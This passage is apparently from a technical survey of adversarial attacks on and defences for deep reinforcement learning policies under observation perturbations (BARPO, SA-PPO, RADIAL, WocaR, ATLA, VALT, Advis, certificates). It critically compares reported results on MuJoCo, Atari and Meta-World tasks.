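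Li and colleagues demonstrate this with a problem that has two states, two actions (A and B), and a discount factor of 0.9. In state 2, both actions give a reward of 0.5, and the agent stays there with probability 0.8 if it takes A and 0.01 if it takes B. In state 1, A gives a reward of −0.45 and leads to state 2 with probability 0.3, while B gives a reward of −0.1 and leads to state 2 with probability 0.01.

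The adversary can show either state in place of the other. The best policy chooses A in both states whatever it observes, so the adversary cannot hurt it. The problem therefore meets the condition of the ISA-MDP, under which the best ordinary policy is also the best robust one.

A policy here is two numbers, the chance of choosing A in each state. The table follows one route from always choosing B to always choosing A. Its values come from the formulas in the paper and are averaged over the two starting states.

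| Chance of A in state 1 | Chance of A in state 2 | Ordinary value | Value under the strongest adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.45 | −1.45 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.22 | −2.09 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | −1.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

The ordinary value rises at every step as the agent first learns to stay in state 2, which makes that state worth reaching, and then learns to accept the penalty for getting there. But halfway along, it takes opposite actions in the two states. An adversary that swaps the states makes it take the penalty to reach state 2 and then leave almost at once. Its value is then −2.09, the lowest any policy can have in this problem.

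Every other route also lowers the max-min value before raising it. Along the gentlest route, which raises the chance of A equally in both states, the value falls from −0.65 to about −0.94, where the chance is 0.34, and then climbs to 1.03. Always choosing B is therefore a local peak for max-min training but not for ordinary training, which reaches the best policy from any start. Li and colleagues found that about a third of starting policies ended at the poor solution under max-min training. That solution's value is less than halfway from the worst policy's to the best policy's.

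### Robust policies joined at a single point

Li and colleagues also used the example to prove a proposition about how robust policies connect. They call a policy robust if the strongest adversary cannot lower its value. In the two-state problem, the robust policies form two groups. In one, the chance of A is the same in both states. In the other, the chance of A in state 2 is at most 0.777 and no higher than in state 1.

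These groups form one connected region, but its two parts meet only at the policy that chooses A with probability about 0.777 in both states. The best policy is in the smaller part. An agent that had to remain perfectly robust throughout training could move between the parts only through that exact policy. Li and colleagues conclude that max-min training tends to have more isolated stationary policies than ordinary training.

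The example supports that conclusion less well than it first appears to, because the single connecting policy doesn't create the trap. The agent is trapped by a dip in the objective at a chance of 0.34, well inside the larger piece. At the narrow point, 0.777, the objective is already rising, so an agent that starts with a chance of 0.5 in both states can climb through it to the best policy. The connecting policy does show how thin the robust region can be.

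Many policies in the second group are also robust only because they are bad. Choosing A in state 1 and B in state 2 is the worst policy in the problem, and it counts as robust because swapping the states would improve it.

### BARPO

If the strongest adversary digs the valleys, a different adversary might leave them shallower. Li and colleagues call their version bilevel adversarially robust policy optimization (BARPO). Its adversary doesn't try to minimise the return. It looks for the observation that changes the policy's action distribution the most:

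$$\nu(s) = \arg\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\,|\,s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\,|\,\hat{s})\big)$$

The KL divergence D_KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For the usual MuJoCo policies, it is half the quantity that the MAD attack maximises, so BARPO in effect trains against MAD.

Each round of training begins with 2,048 steps on true observations. For every state visited, the algorithm takes ten gradient steps, with a little added noise, to search for the observation that changes the actions most. It computes PPO's clipped objective using the action's probability at that observation, multiplies the result by a weight κ, and adds it to the ordinary PPO objective, which Li and colleagues call guidance. The perturbation budget grows from zero to its full size over the first three quarters of training. Training takes about twice as long as with ordinary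 PPO.

A policy's value under this adversary is never lower than under the strongest one, which by definition lowers it most. Fragile policies gain the most from the change, so the valleys in the objective become shallower. A policy that no adversary can hurt keeps its value, so the best robust policy still ranks first if the two objectives share an optimum. Raising values unevenly could still leave old local optima in place or create new ones.

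In the two-state problem, BARPO's adversary always swaps the states, even when the swap helps the agent. Without guidance, the agent then faces the ordinary problem with the labels exchanged, which has no trap. Adding guidance makes always choosing B a local peak again once κ is above about 0.14, because any first step that helps one of the two terms hurts the other about seven times as much. The main MuJoCo results were still good with κ = 0.3 or 1, which suggests that the toy problem is a poor guide to how the full method behaves in large networks.

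Li and colleagues offer a theorem to justify the KL adversary. It shows that when an attack takes small gradient steps to lower the return, the damage is at least proportional to the KL divergence the attack causes. BARPO relies on the converse, that an attack chosen to maximise the divergence also does serious damage, but the theorem does not establish this.

### What changing the adversary achieves

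The experiments separate the effect of the new adversary from the effect of guidance:

| Task | BARPO without guidance, clean | Worst | Max-min with guidance, clean | Worst | Full BARPO, clean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,675 | 1,037 | 3,699 | 1,130 | 3,684 | 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,287 | 3,473 | 4,206 | 2,496 | 4,732 | 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,619 | 3,337 | 4,997 | 1,086 | 4,837 | 3,181 |
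| Ant | 3,647 | 2,659 | 5,390 | 1,185 | 5,024 | 2,825 |

Comparing pure max-min training with BARPO without guidance is the best test of the explanation, because little differs between them except the adversary. Clean returns were 75% to 156% higher with BARPO on the tasks other than Humanoid. Worst-case returns more than doubled on Walker2d and HalfCheetah and rose by 61% on Ant, but by only 4% on Hopper. On Humanoid, the clean return rose from 551 to 6,177, which is higher than that of ordinary PPO.

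These results are good evidence that max-min training failed to reach its own goal, the highest possible return under attack. On HalfCheetah, the max-min policy earned 1,079 under the worst attack, while another method found a policy that earned 3,337. That policy also had a higher clean return, so the max-min policy was not giving up clean return for extra protection. This conclusion holds whether or not the ordinary and robust optima coincide.

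Guidance recovers most of the lost clean return even with the strongest adversary. Max-min training with guidance matched or beat ordinary PPO on Hopper and Ant, came within 1% of it on HalfCheetah and was 10% behind on Walker2d. These clean returns do not look like those of a trapped policy, although Li and colleagues write that many low-return traps persist in this version. Its weakness is its much lower return under attack on HalfCheetah and Ant.

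Full BARPO had a higher clean return than ordinary PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but a lower one on HalfCheetah (by 4%) and Ant (by 7%). Its worst-case return was higher than that of three earlier defences, SA-PPO, RADIAL-PPO and WocaR-PPO. It beat the best of them by 2,699 to 1,064 on Walker2d, but only slightly on Hopper, by 1,340 to 1,286. The Hopper policy still lost almost two thirds of its clean return under the worst attack.

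The weight κ brings back a trade-off between clean return and protection:

| Task | κ | Clean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 5,133 | 749 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.3 | 4,837 | 3,181 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 3,843 | 3,436 |
| Ant | 0.1 | 5,596 | 439 |
| Ant | 0.3 | 5,557 | 1,413 |
| Ant | 1 | 5,024 | 2,825 |

With a lower weight, BARPO would have beaten ordinary PPO's clean return on both tasks, but with much less protection.

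The paper leaves CAR-PPO out of its comparison, although the same group had published it earlier in 2025. The two papers report identical scores for ordinary PPO, so their results should be comparable. CAR-PPO did better than BARPO on all four tasks, both without an attack and under the worst attack. On HalfCheetah, CAR-PPO's worst-case return was 4,860, compared with 3,181 for BARPO.

This is hard to reconcile with the explanation, because CAR-PPO's training attack minimises the clipped objective just as max-min training does. CAR-PPO differs from max-min training with guidance mainly in giving the worst samples more weight, and in tuning this weighting for each task. Evidently, PPO can train against an attack aimed at the return without settling on a weak policy.

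### How far the explanation goes

Li and colleagues support their account with a convergence theorem for max-min training. After K updates, the average squared size of the gradient is at most

$$4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\Delta L}{K}} + c\,\delta$$

Here σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, Δ is how far the initial worst-case value is below the best one, δ is the inaccuracy of the attack, and L and c are constants that depend on how smooth the problem is. Four times as much training halves the first term, but the second shrinks only if the attack becomes more accurate.

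The bound shows that the gradient becomes small, but the return at that point may be good or bad. The gradient can also be small on a plateau or at a saddle point, where the return still rises in some direction. Ordinary policy-gradient methods converge at the same rate, so the theorem cannot explain why the two kinds of training produce such different policies.

The proof also relies on strong assumptions, including that the adversary's objective is strongly convex within the budget, like a bowl with a single lowest point. This fails even for a simple Hopper policy whose average torques are a linear function of the readings. The policy turns 11 readings into three torques, so the adversary can change some combinations of readings without affecting the torques. Its objective is flat in those directions, which a strongly convex function never is. Li and colleagues accept that such assumptions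 may not hold for deep networks. They list weaker conditions that might replace them, and say that the proof serves only to support their main argument.

Another theorem links robustness to how flat the objective is around a stationary policy, which the paper treats as a sign of better generalisation. The theorem assumes that training is stable near the peak and that the step size is at least 2/λ, where λ is the smallest curvature there. With steps that large, gradient ascent overshoots the peak in every direction and lands at least as far away on the other side. It is hard to see how training could be stable under that condition, so the theorem adds little.

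The main evidence for the traps themselves is the two-state problem, which differs from robot control in two ways. Its best policy ignores the observation, whereas a walking robot has to react to what it senses, and an adversary can exploit any policy that reacts. Ordinary training also finds a policy in the two-state problem that is both optimal and perfectly robust, so the problem cannot explain why ordinary PPO policies are fragile in MuJoCo.

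A policy with two adjustable numbers is also weak evidence about networks with thousands of weights, which may have routes around a valley, or many more traps. The paper's landscape pictures for ordinary training, max-min training and BARPO are illustrations, not measurements of the trained networks. Researchers could test the explanation directly by checking whether the gradient has vanished at a max-min policy, or whether ordinary training from that policy quickly improves it. Without such tests, slow learning or a poorly approximated attack could still account for part of the loss.

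Research on adversaries that change the environment's dynamics offers some support for the second possibility. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Adversarial Training Towards Policies with Improved Robustness*, warn that the worst-case problem is so complex that max-min training can become over-optimistic. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, argue that approximations of the true worst case leave blind spots, which can make training unstable or policies too cautious. Both groups attribute the problem at least partly to an adversary that misses the true worst case, whereas Li and colleagues blame one that is too strong.

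The claim that the two objectives share an optimum is the weakest part of the argument. It depends on the ISA-MDP's restriction on the adversary, which the MuJoCo experiments did not impose, so both training and test attacks could use the whole budget. Li (2024), the paper's lead author, had acknowledged in a conference talk, *Adversarial Robustness of RL*, that there may be no optimal robust policy without that restriction. Some of BARPO's loss of clean return on Ant may therefore be unavoidable for any method that trains a robust policy.

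## Adversarial training redesigned for control

CAR-PPO and BARPO belong to a family of defences that began in 2020. Most, including these two, apply the attack only when computing the training loss. A smaller group still attacks the agent as it acts, but uses an adversary that learns to plan ahead.

### Penalties for sensitive policies

Zhang and colleagues based their defence on their 2020 bound, which caps the damage from an attack at a multiple of D, the largest share of probability that the attack can shift between actions. The bound is nearly useless as a guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, it equals 19,802 D, but no attack can reduce a policy's return by more than 100, so the bound is informative only when D is below about 0.5%. For a policy with a single normally distributed action, D stays that small only if the attack moves the mean by no more than 1.3% of the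 standard deviation.

The bound is more useful as a guide to what training should reduce. D is hard to compute for most distributions, but it is never more than √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence between the action distributions at the true and false observations. For the usual MuJoCo policies, with mean μ(s) and fixed covariance Σ, the divergence has a simple form. Adding it up over the states in a batch gives the SA-PPO penalty:

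$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{s}\ \max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}\ (\mu(\hat{s})-\mu(s))^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\mu(\hat{s})-\mu(s))$$

The algorithm multiplies this penalty by a weight and adds it to the PPO loss. It either finds the inner maximum with noisy gradient steps, as in the MAD attack, or overestimates it by computing the range of possible values at each layer of the network. The bound requires D to be small in every state, but the penalty covers only the states the agent visited, so a low penalty does not guarantee that the bound's condition holds.

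This design avoids two problems of the classifier recipe. The penalty compares the policy's action at a false observation with its action at the true one, so it needs no correct label. The agent also collects its data without an attack, so the rewards and value estimates stay accurate. But a policy that ignores its input has a penalty of zero, so the penalty's weight is important. Zhang and colleagues chose the weight from six values for each PPO task.

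SA-DDPG applies the same idea to policies that output a single action, and penalises the distance between π(s) and π(ŝ). A DQN policy either keeps its preferred action or changes it, so D is always 0 or 1 and gives no gradient to follow. SA-DQN works with the Q-values instead. If a\*(s) is the preferred action at the true observation, the penalty is

$$\sum_s \max\left\{\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}\ \max_{a\neq a^*(s)}\left[Q(\hat{s},a)-Q(\hat{s},a^*(s))\right],\ -c\right\}$$

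The penalty is positive if any allowed observation gives another action a higher value than the preferred one. It stops falling once the preferred action leads by c for every observation within the perturbation budget, so training does not widen the gap indefinitely.

The table gives results for the versions that use noisy gradient steps. "Attacked" is the lowest return under five attacks, none of which uses a learned adversary.

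| Algorithm and task | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | With penalty, clean | With penalty, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |
| DDPG, Ant | 1,487 | 142 | 2,186 | 2,007 |
| DDPG, Hopper | 3,302 | 606 | 3,068 | 1,609 |
| DDPG, Walker2d | 1,870 | 790 | 3,318 | 1,210 |

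On Humanoid, the penalty raised the clean return by a quarter, and the policy kept 92% of that return under attack. In the Atari games, SA-DQN trained with layer-by-layer ranges scored 21 in Pong, 30 in Freeway and 1,232 in BankHeist under the ten-step PGD attack that ruins ordinary DQN policies. This training lowered the clean score in Freeway from 34 to 30.

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) later showed that an SA-PPO policy can fail under stronger attacks. The policy, trained for Walker2d, had a return of 4,323 without attack and at least 3,967 under random noise, gradient attacks, the RS attack and learned adversaries trained with PPO. Its return fell below 300 against the same kinds of adversary trained with soft actor-critic (SAC). SA-PPO penalizes changes of action at each state separately, and this penalty does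 not distinguish a harmless change from one that starts a fall.

### Losses built on worst-case ranges

RADIAL, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2021, builds the worst case into the reinforcement learning loss. For PPO, it computes a range for each component of the mean action over all allowed observations. Within these ranges, it picks the mean that makes a good action least likely or a bad action most likely. It then uses the resulting probability in PPO's clipped objective, much as the later CAR-PPO does. Because the ranges cover every allowed observation, the result is an upper bound on the loss at any of them. RADIAL computes the range for each joint separately, so it may train against a combination that no single false observation can produce.

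RADIAL still uses advantages estimated without an adversary, so it does not account for what later attacks could do. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun et al., 2022) illustrates the problem with two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both routes are safe without an attack. On the route near the bomb, a smooth policy changes its action only slightly under attack, but that is enough to hit the bomb.

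Their method, WocaR, learns a second critic that estimates the return under the worst attack. Its target for an observed transition is

$$r + \gamma \min_{a'\in A_{\text{adv}}(s')} \underline{Q}(s',a')$$

where A_adv(s′) holds the actions that an adversary could induce in the next state. Suppose three actions there are worth 10, 8 and 2, and the adversary can make the policy choose either of the first two. An ordinary critic following the best action would use 10, and this one uses 8. It does not use 2, because no allowed observation leads to that action. Liang and colleagues proved that repeating this update converges to the policy's true value under its strongest adversary. With layer-by-layer ranges, the set may include actions that the adversary cannot really induce, and the estimate is then too low.

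WocaR trains the policy to prefer actions that score well with both critics. It also applies a smoothness penalty, weighted more heavily in states where the wrong action would do more harm. The critic learns from data the agent has already collected, so the method needs no extra steps in the environment. Liang and colleagues reported 20% more return on Walker2d under the strongest attack than the best earlier method, with about half the training steps.

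### Training against a learned adversary

Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), introduced by Zhang and colleagues in 2021, is the closest of these methods to adversarial training for classifiers. It holds the policy fixed while PPO trains an adversary against it, then holds the adversary fixed while the policy trains on attacked observations, and repeats. ATLA uses the adversary from the SA-RL attack. PA-ATLA, from Sun and colleagues, replaces it with their PA-AD attacker.

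Both methods have to run the environment for two learners. In Nakanishi and colleagues' experiments, ATLA and PA-ATLA used 10 million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah and 20 million on Ant, twice as many as ordinary PPO. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found that training for the same number of steps on HalfCheetah took 2.1 times as long with ATLA as with ordinary PPO, and 3.9 times as long with PA-ATLA. SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR all took about twice as long as ordinary PPO.

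Two later comparisons, Nakanishi et al. (2025) and Andam et al. (2026), differ widely on how much this effort achieves. The figures are the lowest returns under attack in each paper.

| Method | HalfCheetah, 2025 | HalfCheetah, 2026 | Hopper, 2025 | Hopper, 2026 | Walker2d, 2025 | Walker2d, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 2,839 | 3,796 | 1,528 | 1,129 | 281 | 401 |
| RADIAL | – | 4,028 | – | 859 | – | 543 |
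| ATLA | 3,504 | 343 | 1,806 | 869 | 2,359 | 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 3,235 | 1,934 | 1,020 | 615 | 1,625 | 1,624 |
| WocaR | 1,566 | −89 | 1,575 | 596 | 3,791 | 185 |

ATLA was the best of these methods on HalfCheetah and Hopper in 2025 but not on any task in 2026. WocaR fell from first to last on Walker2d. The 2025 versions of ATLA and PA-ATLA mostly included a smoothness penalty, whereas Andam and colleagues tested every method without additions and limited each to 2 million steps. They attacked each policy with 2,328 learned adversaries, compared with the 30 to 200 typical of earlier work.

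The number of adversaries matters because a good attack on one defence is often a poor attack on another. Andam and colleagues trained 432 versions of the PA-AD adversary, with different settings, against each of six defences. The strongest 5% against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5% against the others. A researcher who tunes an adversary against one defence and reuses it on another will probably make the second look more robust than it is.

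Neither comparison shows a reliable benefit from the learned adversary. SA-PPO's plain smoothness penalty did better than ATLA on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d in the 2026 comparison, and had the best result of any PPO method on Ant, 3,196, in the 2025 one. These methods are now mainly baselines, but a new defence's added complexity is not justified unless it beats SA-PPO.

### A virtual adversary for off-policy learning

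ATLA is hard to combine with off-policy algorithms such as SAC, which reuse old data to reduce the number of environment steps they need. Its adversary has to learn from episodes of the current policy, and a replay buffer mostly holds episodes of earlier ones. Virtual alternative training (VALT), developed by Nakanishi and colleagues, avoids this problem by removing the adversary's own training.

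VALT relies on the fact that the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's. Once a critic has learned how much the agent earns under attack, the same critic gives the adversary's value with the sign reversed. Let V(s, ŝ) be the value of being in state s while acting on observation ŝ. VALT's adversary shows ŝ with probability proportional to

$$p(\hat{s}\,|\,s)\,e^{-V(s,\hat{s})/\alpha}$$

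where p is uniform over the budget. If two possible observations have values of 90 and 100 and α = 10, the adversary shows the worse one 73% of the time. A smaller α brings it closer to always choosing the worst. The randomness makes the adversary less extreme than the one in max-min training, and Nakanishi and colleagues argue that it also makes the balance between the two sides easier to find.

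VALT-SOFT trains a network to produce this distribution. VALT-EPS approximates a similar one by mixing uniform noise with the worst observation a gradient attack can find. With both methods, the agent usually collects half its data on true observations. When VALT-SOFT collected all its data on attacked observations in Ant, the policy became too pessimistic and training failed, much as it did with the classifier recipe.

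The experiments compared VALT with ordinary SAC, SAC plus the smoothness penalty, and a SAC agent trained against a real adversary that learned with PPO. Each figure under "worst" is the lowest return across the attacks for the median training run.

| Task | SAC, clean | SAC, worst | Smoothness penalty, worst | Real adversary, worst | VALT-EPS, worst | VALT-SOFT, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
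| HalfCheetah | 10,985 | −51 | 2,026 | 1,823 | 4,647 | 3,584 |
| Hopper | 3,199 | 2,979 | 2,947 | 3,198 | 3,212 | 2,986 |
| Walker2d | 5,866 | 337 | 5,180 | 1,343 | 3,442 | 4,981 |
| Ant | 6,583 | −1,953 | 68 | −354 | 1,487 | 2,757 |

VALT clearly did better than the version with the real adversary on every task except Hopper, where ordinary SAC was already robust. It also used between 0.5 and 3 million steps, compared with 5.5 to 13 million. Its advantage over simpler defences is less consistent. The smoothness penalty alone did best on Walker2d, and SA-PPO's 3,196 on Ant is higher than either VALT result, although it took 10 million steps. On the other three tasks, VALT also included the smoothness penalty, so the virtual adversary accounts for only part of the improvement. Robustness on HalfCheetah also came with a much lower clean return, which for VALT-EPS was 6,027, little more than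 half that of ordinary SAC.

### Estimating attacked return from ordinary episodes

Andam and colleagues' method, Advis, uses importance sampling and needs neither an adversary nor a second critic. Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate how one policy would perform from episodes collected with another. An episode counts double if the policy being evaluated would have been twice as likely to take its actions as the policy that collected it.

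For each action taken, Advis computes RADIAL's worst-case probability π_wc and divides it by the probability with which the agent chose the action. The product of these ratios over an episode gives its weight:

$$\hat{J} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{wc}}(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)}\right]R_i$$

Multiplying the ratios lets the estimate reflect attacks over many steps, which RADIAL's loss does not do. Training then either maximises Ĵ or penalises the gap between Ĵ and the clean return. None of the three losses Andam and colleagues tried was best on every task.

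Each episode's weight is a product of per-step probability ratios, which makes it unstable over long episodes. If an attack made each action only 5% less likely, a 100-step episode would have a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, and a few unusual episodes would dominate the average. Advis therefore works on short windows of each episode, rescales the weights, and raises the perturbation budget gradually.

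The estimate Ĵ is best treated as a training signal that tends to fall when the policy is fragile. RADIAL's formula may use one false observation to make a good action unlikely and a different one to make a bad action likely in the same state. The resulting probabilities need not add up to one, so Ĵ is not exactly the return of any policy that an adversary could cause. Andam and colleagues therefore overstate its accuracy when they describe it as unbiased, or at least accurate with enough data.

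The table compares Advis with the best of the five earlier methods on each task, using the same 2,328 adversaries.

| Task | Advis, clean | Advis, worst | Best earlier method | Its clean return | Its worst return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,781 | 4,111 | RADIAL | 4,054 | 4,028 |
| Hopper | 2,600 | 1,569 | SA-PPO | 3,555 | 1,129 |
| Walker2d | 4,627 | 2,155 | PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 |

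Advis had the highest worst-case return on all three tasks, though its lead on HalfCheetah was only 2%. Its clean returns on Hopper and Walker2d were well below those of the methods it beat. On Walker2d, its average return was higher than SA-PPO's against the strongest 1% or 2% of adversaries, but lower against the strongest 5% or 10%. With similar batch sizes, Advis took 1.4 times as long to train as ordinary PPO.

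The researchers chose every method's final settings by testing candidates against the full set of adversaries, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic. They trained each agent with three random seeds and left CAR-PPO and BARPO out of the comparison.

### Cautious behaviour with ordinary targets

A different kind of defence changes how the trained agent chooses actions. In belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning, which Sun and Zheng proposed earlier, the agent keeps a set of possible true states. After each observation, it removes every state too far from that observation to have produced it. After each action, it moves the remaining states forward according to the environment's rules. It chooses the action whose lowest Q-value across the set is highest. The method uses the same worst-case reasoning in its training targets.

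In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) asked which of these uses provides the protection. Their variant, PB-GT, acts cautiously on attacked observations during training but learns from ordinary Q-learning targets. After training, it drops the set of states and takes the action with the highest Q-value.

In one test, an agent moves across a square towards a goal while avoiding bombs, and an adversary can shift its reported position by up to half a step in each direction. These are the average results of ten training runs:

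| Method | Clean | Under an attack aimed at its own decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 4.1 | −20.8 |
| PB-GT | 4.6 | −16.1 |
| Full pessimistic method | 3.7 | 2.0 |

PB-GT was hardly more robust than ordinary Q-learning. The researchers then applied the cautious decision rule to its Q-function at test time, without further training. Over five runs, this combination had a return of 1.9 under the same kind of attack, compared with 0.8 for the full method. In this task, nearly all the protection came from the decision rule.

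This result helps narrow down why the classifier recipe fails in Q-learning. Keeping the attack out of the targets is evidently not enough to fix it. PB-GT computes its targets from the true next state, so the attack cannot corrupt them. But it also updates the Q-value at the true current state, so the network never learns what to do with a false observation. The attack affects only which states the agent visits, and with enough data the method should learn the same Q-function as ordinary Q-learning. CAR-DQN also keeps the attack out of its targets, but it applies the attack to the estimate being trained.

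The cautious rule has drawbacks. On a small grid of 25 squares, where the adversary could report a neighbouring square, the full method was so cautious that about 70% of its episodes ran to the 1,000-step limit even without an attack. Its average clean return was −687, compared with 7 for ordinary Q-learning. The agent could typically narrow its position only to three or four squares, and near a bomb every move looked dangerous from at least one of them. The rule also has to search the set of possible states before each decision, and the version tested on the continuous tasks needs an exact model of the environment. All the tests used small problems, namely the two grids and CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart.

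### Attacks that steer behaviour

Nearly all these defences assume an adversary that wants to lower the agent's return. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) studies an adversary that wants the agent to behave in a specific way. For example, an attacker might make a self-driving car slow down at a chosen crossing to cause congestion without causing an accident.

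The attack needs only a few demonstrations of the behaviour the attacker wants. One network learns to tell these demonstrations from the victim's behaviour under attack. The adversary earns a reward when the network cannot tell them apart, and learns to choose false observations that earn this reward. It does not need the victim's weights, and one version does not need to see the victim's actions either.

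The main tests used Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The victim had learned one task, such as opening a window, and the adversary tried to make it do the opposite. The perturbation budget was 0.3, twice the largest budget usually used for HalfCheetah. The table shows the highest reward that any of six attacks achieved on the adversary's task, so lower numbers mean better protection. TDRT is Yamabe and colleagues' own defence.

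| Adversary's goal | No defence | ATLA | PA-ATLA | WocaR | SA-PPO | TDRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 4,505 | 4,270 | 4,041 | 575 | 485 | 482 |
| Close drawer | 4,760 | 4,858 | 4,868 | 4,867 | 4 | 4,860 |
| Close tap | 3,409 | 4,108 | 4,012 | 2,829 | 1,559 | 1,789 |
| Unlock door | 3,421 | 3,277 | 2,806 | 1,073 | 787 | 691 |
| Pull handle | 4,268 | 532 | 512 | 33 | 10 | 7 |

An arm trained to close the window normally scores about 4,540, so the attack on the undefended policy succeeded almost completely. ATLA and PA-ATLA gave little protection in most of the ten tasks, although they worked well when the goal was to pull a handle. Both methods train the policy against adversaries that lower its reward, and an adversary with another goal can use perturbations that did not appear in training. Smoothing does not depend on the adversary's goal, because a false observation that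 barely changes the action is of little use to any adversary.

Yamabe and colleagues proved an upper bound on the adversary's gain, whatever its goal, that depends on how much the attack changes the action distribution. Changes early in an episode count for more because they affect everything that follows. TDRT therefore multiplies SA-PPO's penalty at step t by γᵗ, which leaves the policy freer to react later in the episode.

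TDRT raised clean returns by an average of 28% over SA-PPO, but two tasks account for much of that, and the median gain was 13%. The largest gain, 97%, came in the drawer-closing task, where TDRT gave no protection. SA-PPO stopped the attack there, but its clean return was only 2,156, about half of TDRT's. Smoothing is the better defence against steering, but the drawer task shows that it can greatly reduce clean returns and that a weaker version can fail abruptly.

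### What certificates guarantee

A certificate covers every attack within a stated limit, whereas the returns above come from particular attacks. The action certificates used with DQN policies each cover one decision, but if they hold at every step of an episode, they rule out both steering and lost reward. Liang and colleagues criticise defences that certify each action separately, because an action that looks safe now can lead to a state where later attacks are very effective.

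A return certificate covers the whole episode, usually by adding random noise to every observation before the policy sees it. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, developed an early method of this kind. The noise hides small perturbations. If it has standard deviation σ and the adversary moves one observation by a distance ε, the share of probability that the move can shift is

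$$2\Phi\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right)-1$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At ε = σ this is 38%, so if returns lie between 0 and 100, the expected return can fall by at most 38 points. At ε = 4σ it is 95%, and the certificate guarantees little more than the lowest possible return.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extended such certificates to users who care about bad outcomes as well as the average. Their measure of a random return R is

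$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right],\qquad \beta<0$$

which is roughly the mean minus |β|/2 times the variance. With β = −0.6, a policy that always earns 1 scores 1, while a policy that earns 0 or 2 with equal chance scores about 0.72. The method runs many noisy episodes without an attack, then solves an optimisation problem to find how low this score could fall under any allowed attack. Because it works from a sample, the guarantee holds with 99% confidence.

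They also trained policies with different degrees of risk aversion and compared the certified scores. In Lunar Lander, the certificates improved as β in training went from −0.3 to −0.7, then worsened at −0.8. A simpler problem, in which an agent decides when to repair a machine, suggests why. Repairs cost 2 before the machine breaks down and 5 afterwards. A cautious agent repairs earlier, so a slightly wrong reading of the machine's condition is less likely to change its decision, but an agent that is too cautious wastes money on repairs.

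These guarantees apply only to the policy with noise added, which may perform worse than the original. The budget also covers the whole episode, whereas the usual MuJoCo adversary can change every reading by its full budget at every step. Over 1,000 steps of HalfCheetah, such an adversary would need a whole-episode budget of about 20, measured as the Euclidean length of all the changes together, but Li, Panda and Xiang tested budgets only up to 1. In Lunar Lander, their noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, so by the formula above, even a budget of 0.2 leaves almost no guarantee.

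Their derivation also assumes that the adversary perturbs only the first observation, which Kumar and colleagues had shown to be the worst case for their own certificate. Neither kind of certificate covers changes outside its budget, such as the natural image changes that Korkmaz tested. A return certificate also does not rule out steering, because an adversary may be able to change what the agent does without reducing its reward.

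## Natural changes to the image and the case for ordinary training

Defences for Atari policies usually prepare them for changes of one grey level per pixel. Tilting a camera by a degree or slightly increasing the brightness changes many pixels by far more. In a 2023 paper, Korkmaz objected to the usual threat model and tested how policies cope with such changes. Korkmaz claims that they damage a policy about as badly as an optimised attack does, and that ordinary training gives more robust policies than two well-known defences. The evidence of damage is strong, but the comparison with the defences depends heavily on how large the changes are.

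### High-sensitivity directions

Korkmaz describes the experiments as moving through the "deep neural policy manifold", which here means the surface formed by a trained policy's outputs as the observed image changes and the policy's weights stay fixed.

A high-sensitivity direction is a small change to observations that causes a large loss of return. Formally, let ξ(s, π) be a rule that gives a change for every state s and policy π, and let R be the return. The rule is an (ε, δ)-high-sensitivity direction if the changed image always stays within a perceptual distance ε of the original and

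$$\mathbb{E}\left[R \mid \text{acting on } s+\xi(s,\pi)\right] \;<\; \delta\;\mathbb{E}\left[R \mid \text{acting on } s\right]$$

With δ = 0.1, a policy that normally earns 800 points has to fall below 80. The definition works only for positive returns. If a policy normally earns −10 and δ is 0.5, the threshold is −5, and the policy is already below it when the image is unchanged.

Attacks such as PGD use the policy's gradients to choose a perturbation. A fixed high-sensitivity direction is one that depends only on the state and lowers the reward of every policy in a chosen set. Rotating each frame by one degree is a candidate because it requires no knowledge of the policy's weights or training.

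The ε in this definition is not a pixel budget. Korkmaz measures distance with LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which compares how an image-recognition network responds to two pictures. The method runs both pictures through the network and rescales the activations at each position to unit length. It multiplies each channel by a fixed weight, squares the differences between the two pictures, averages them over positions and adds up the layers:

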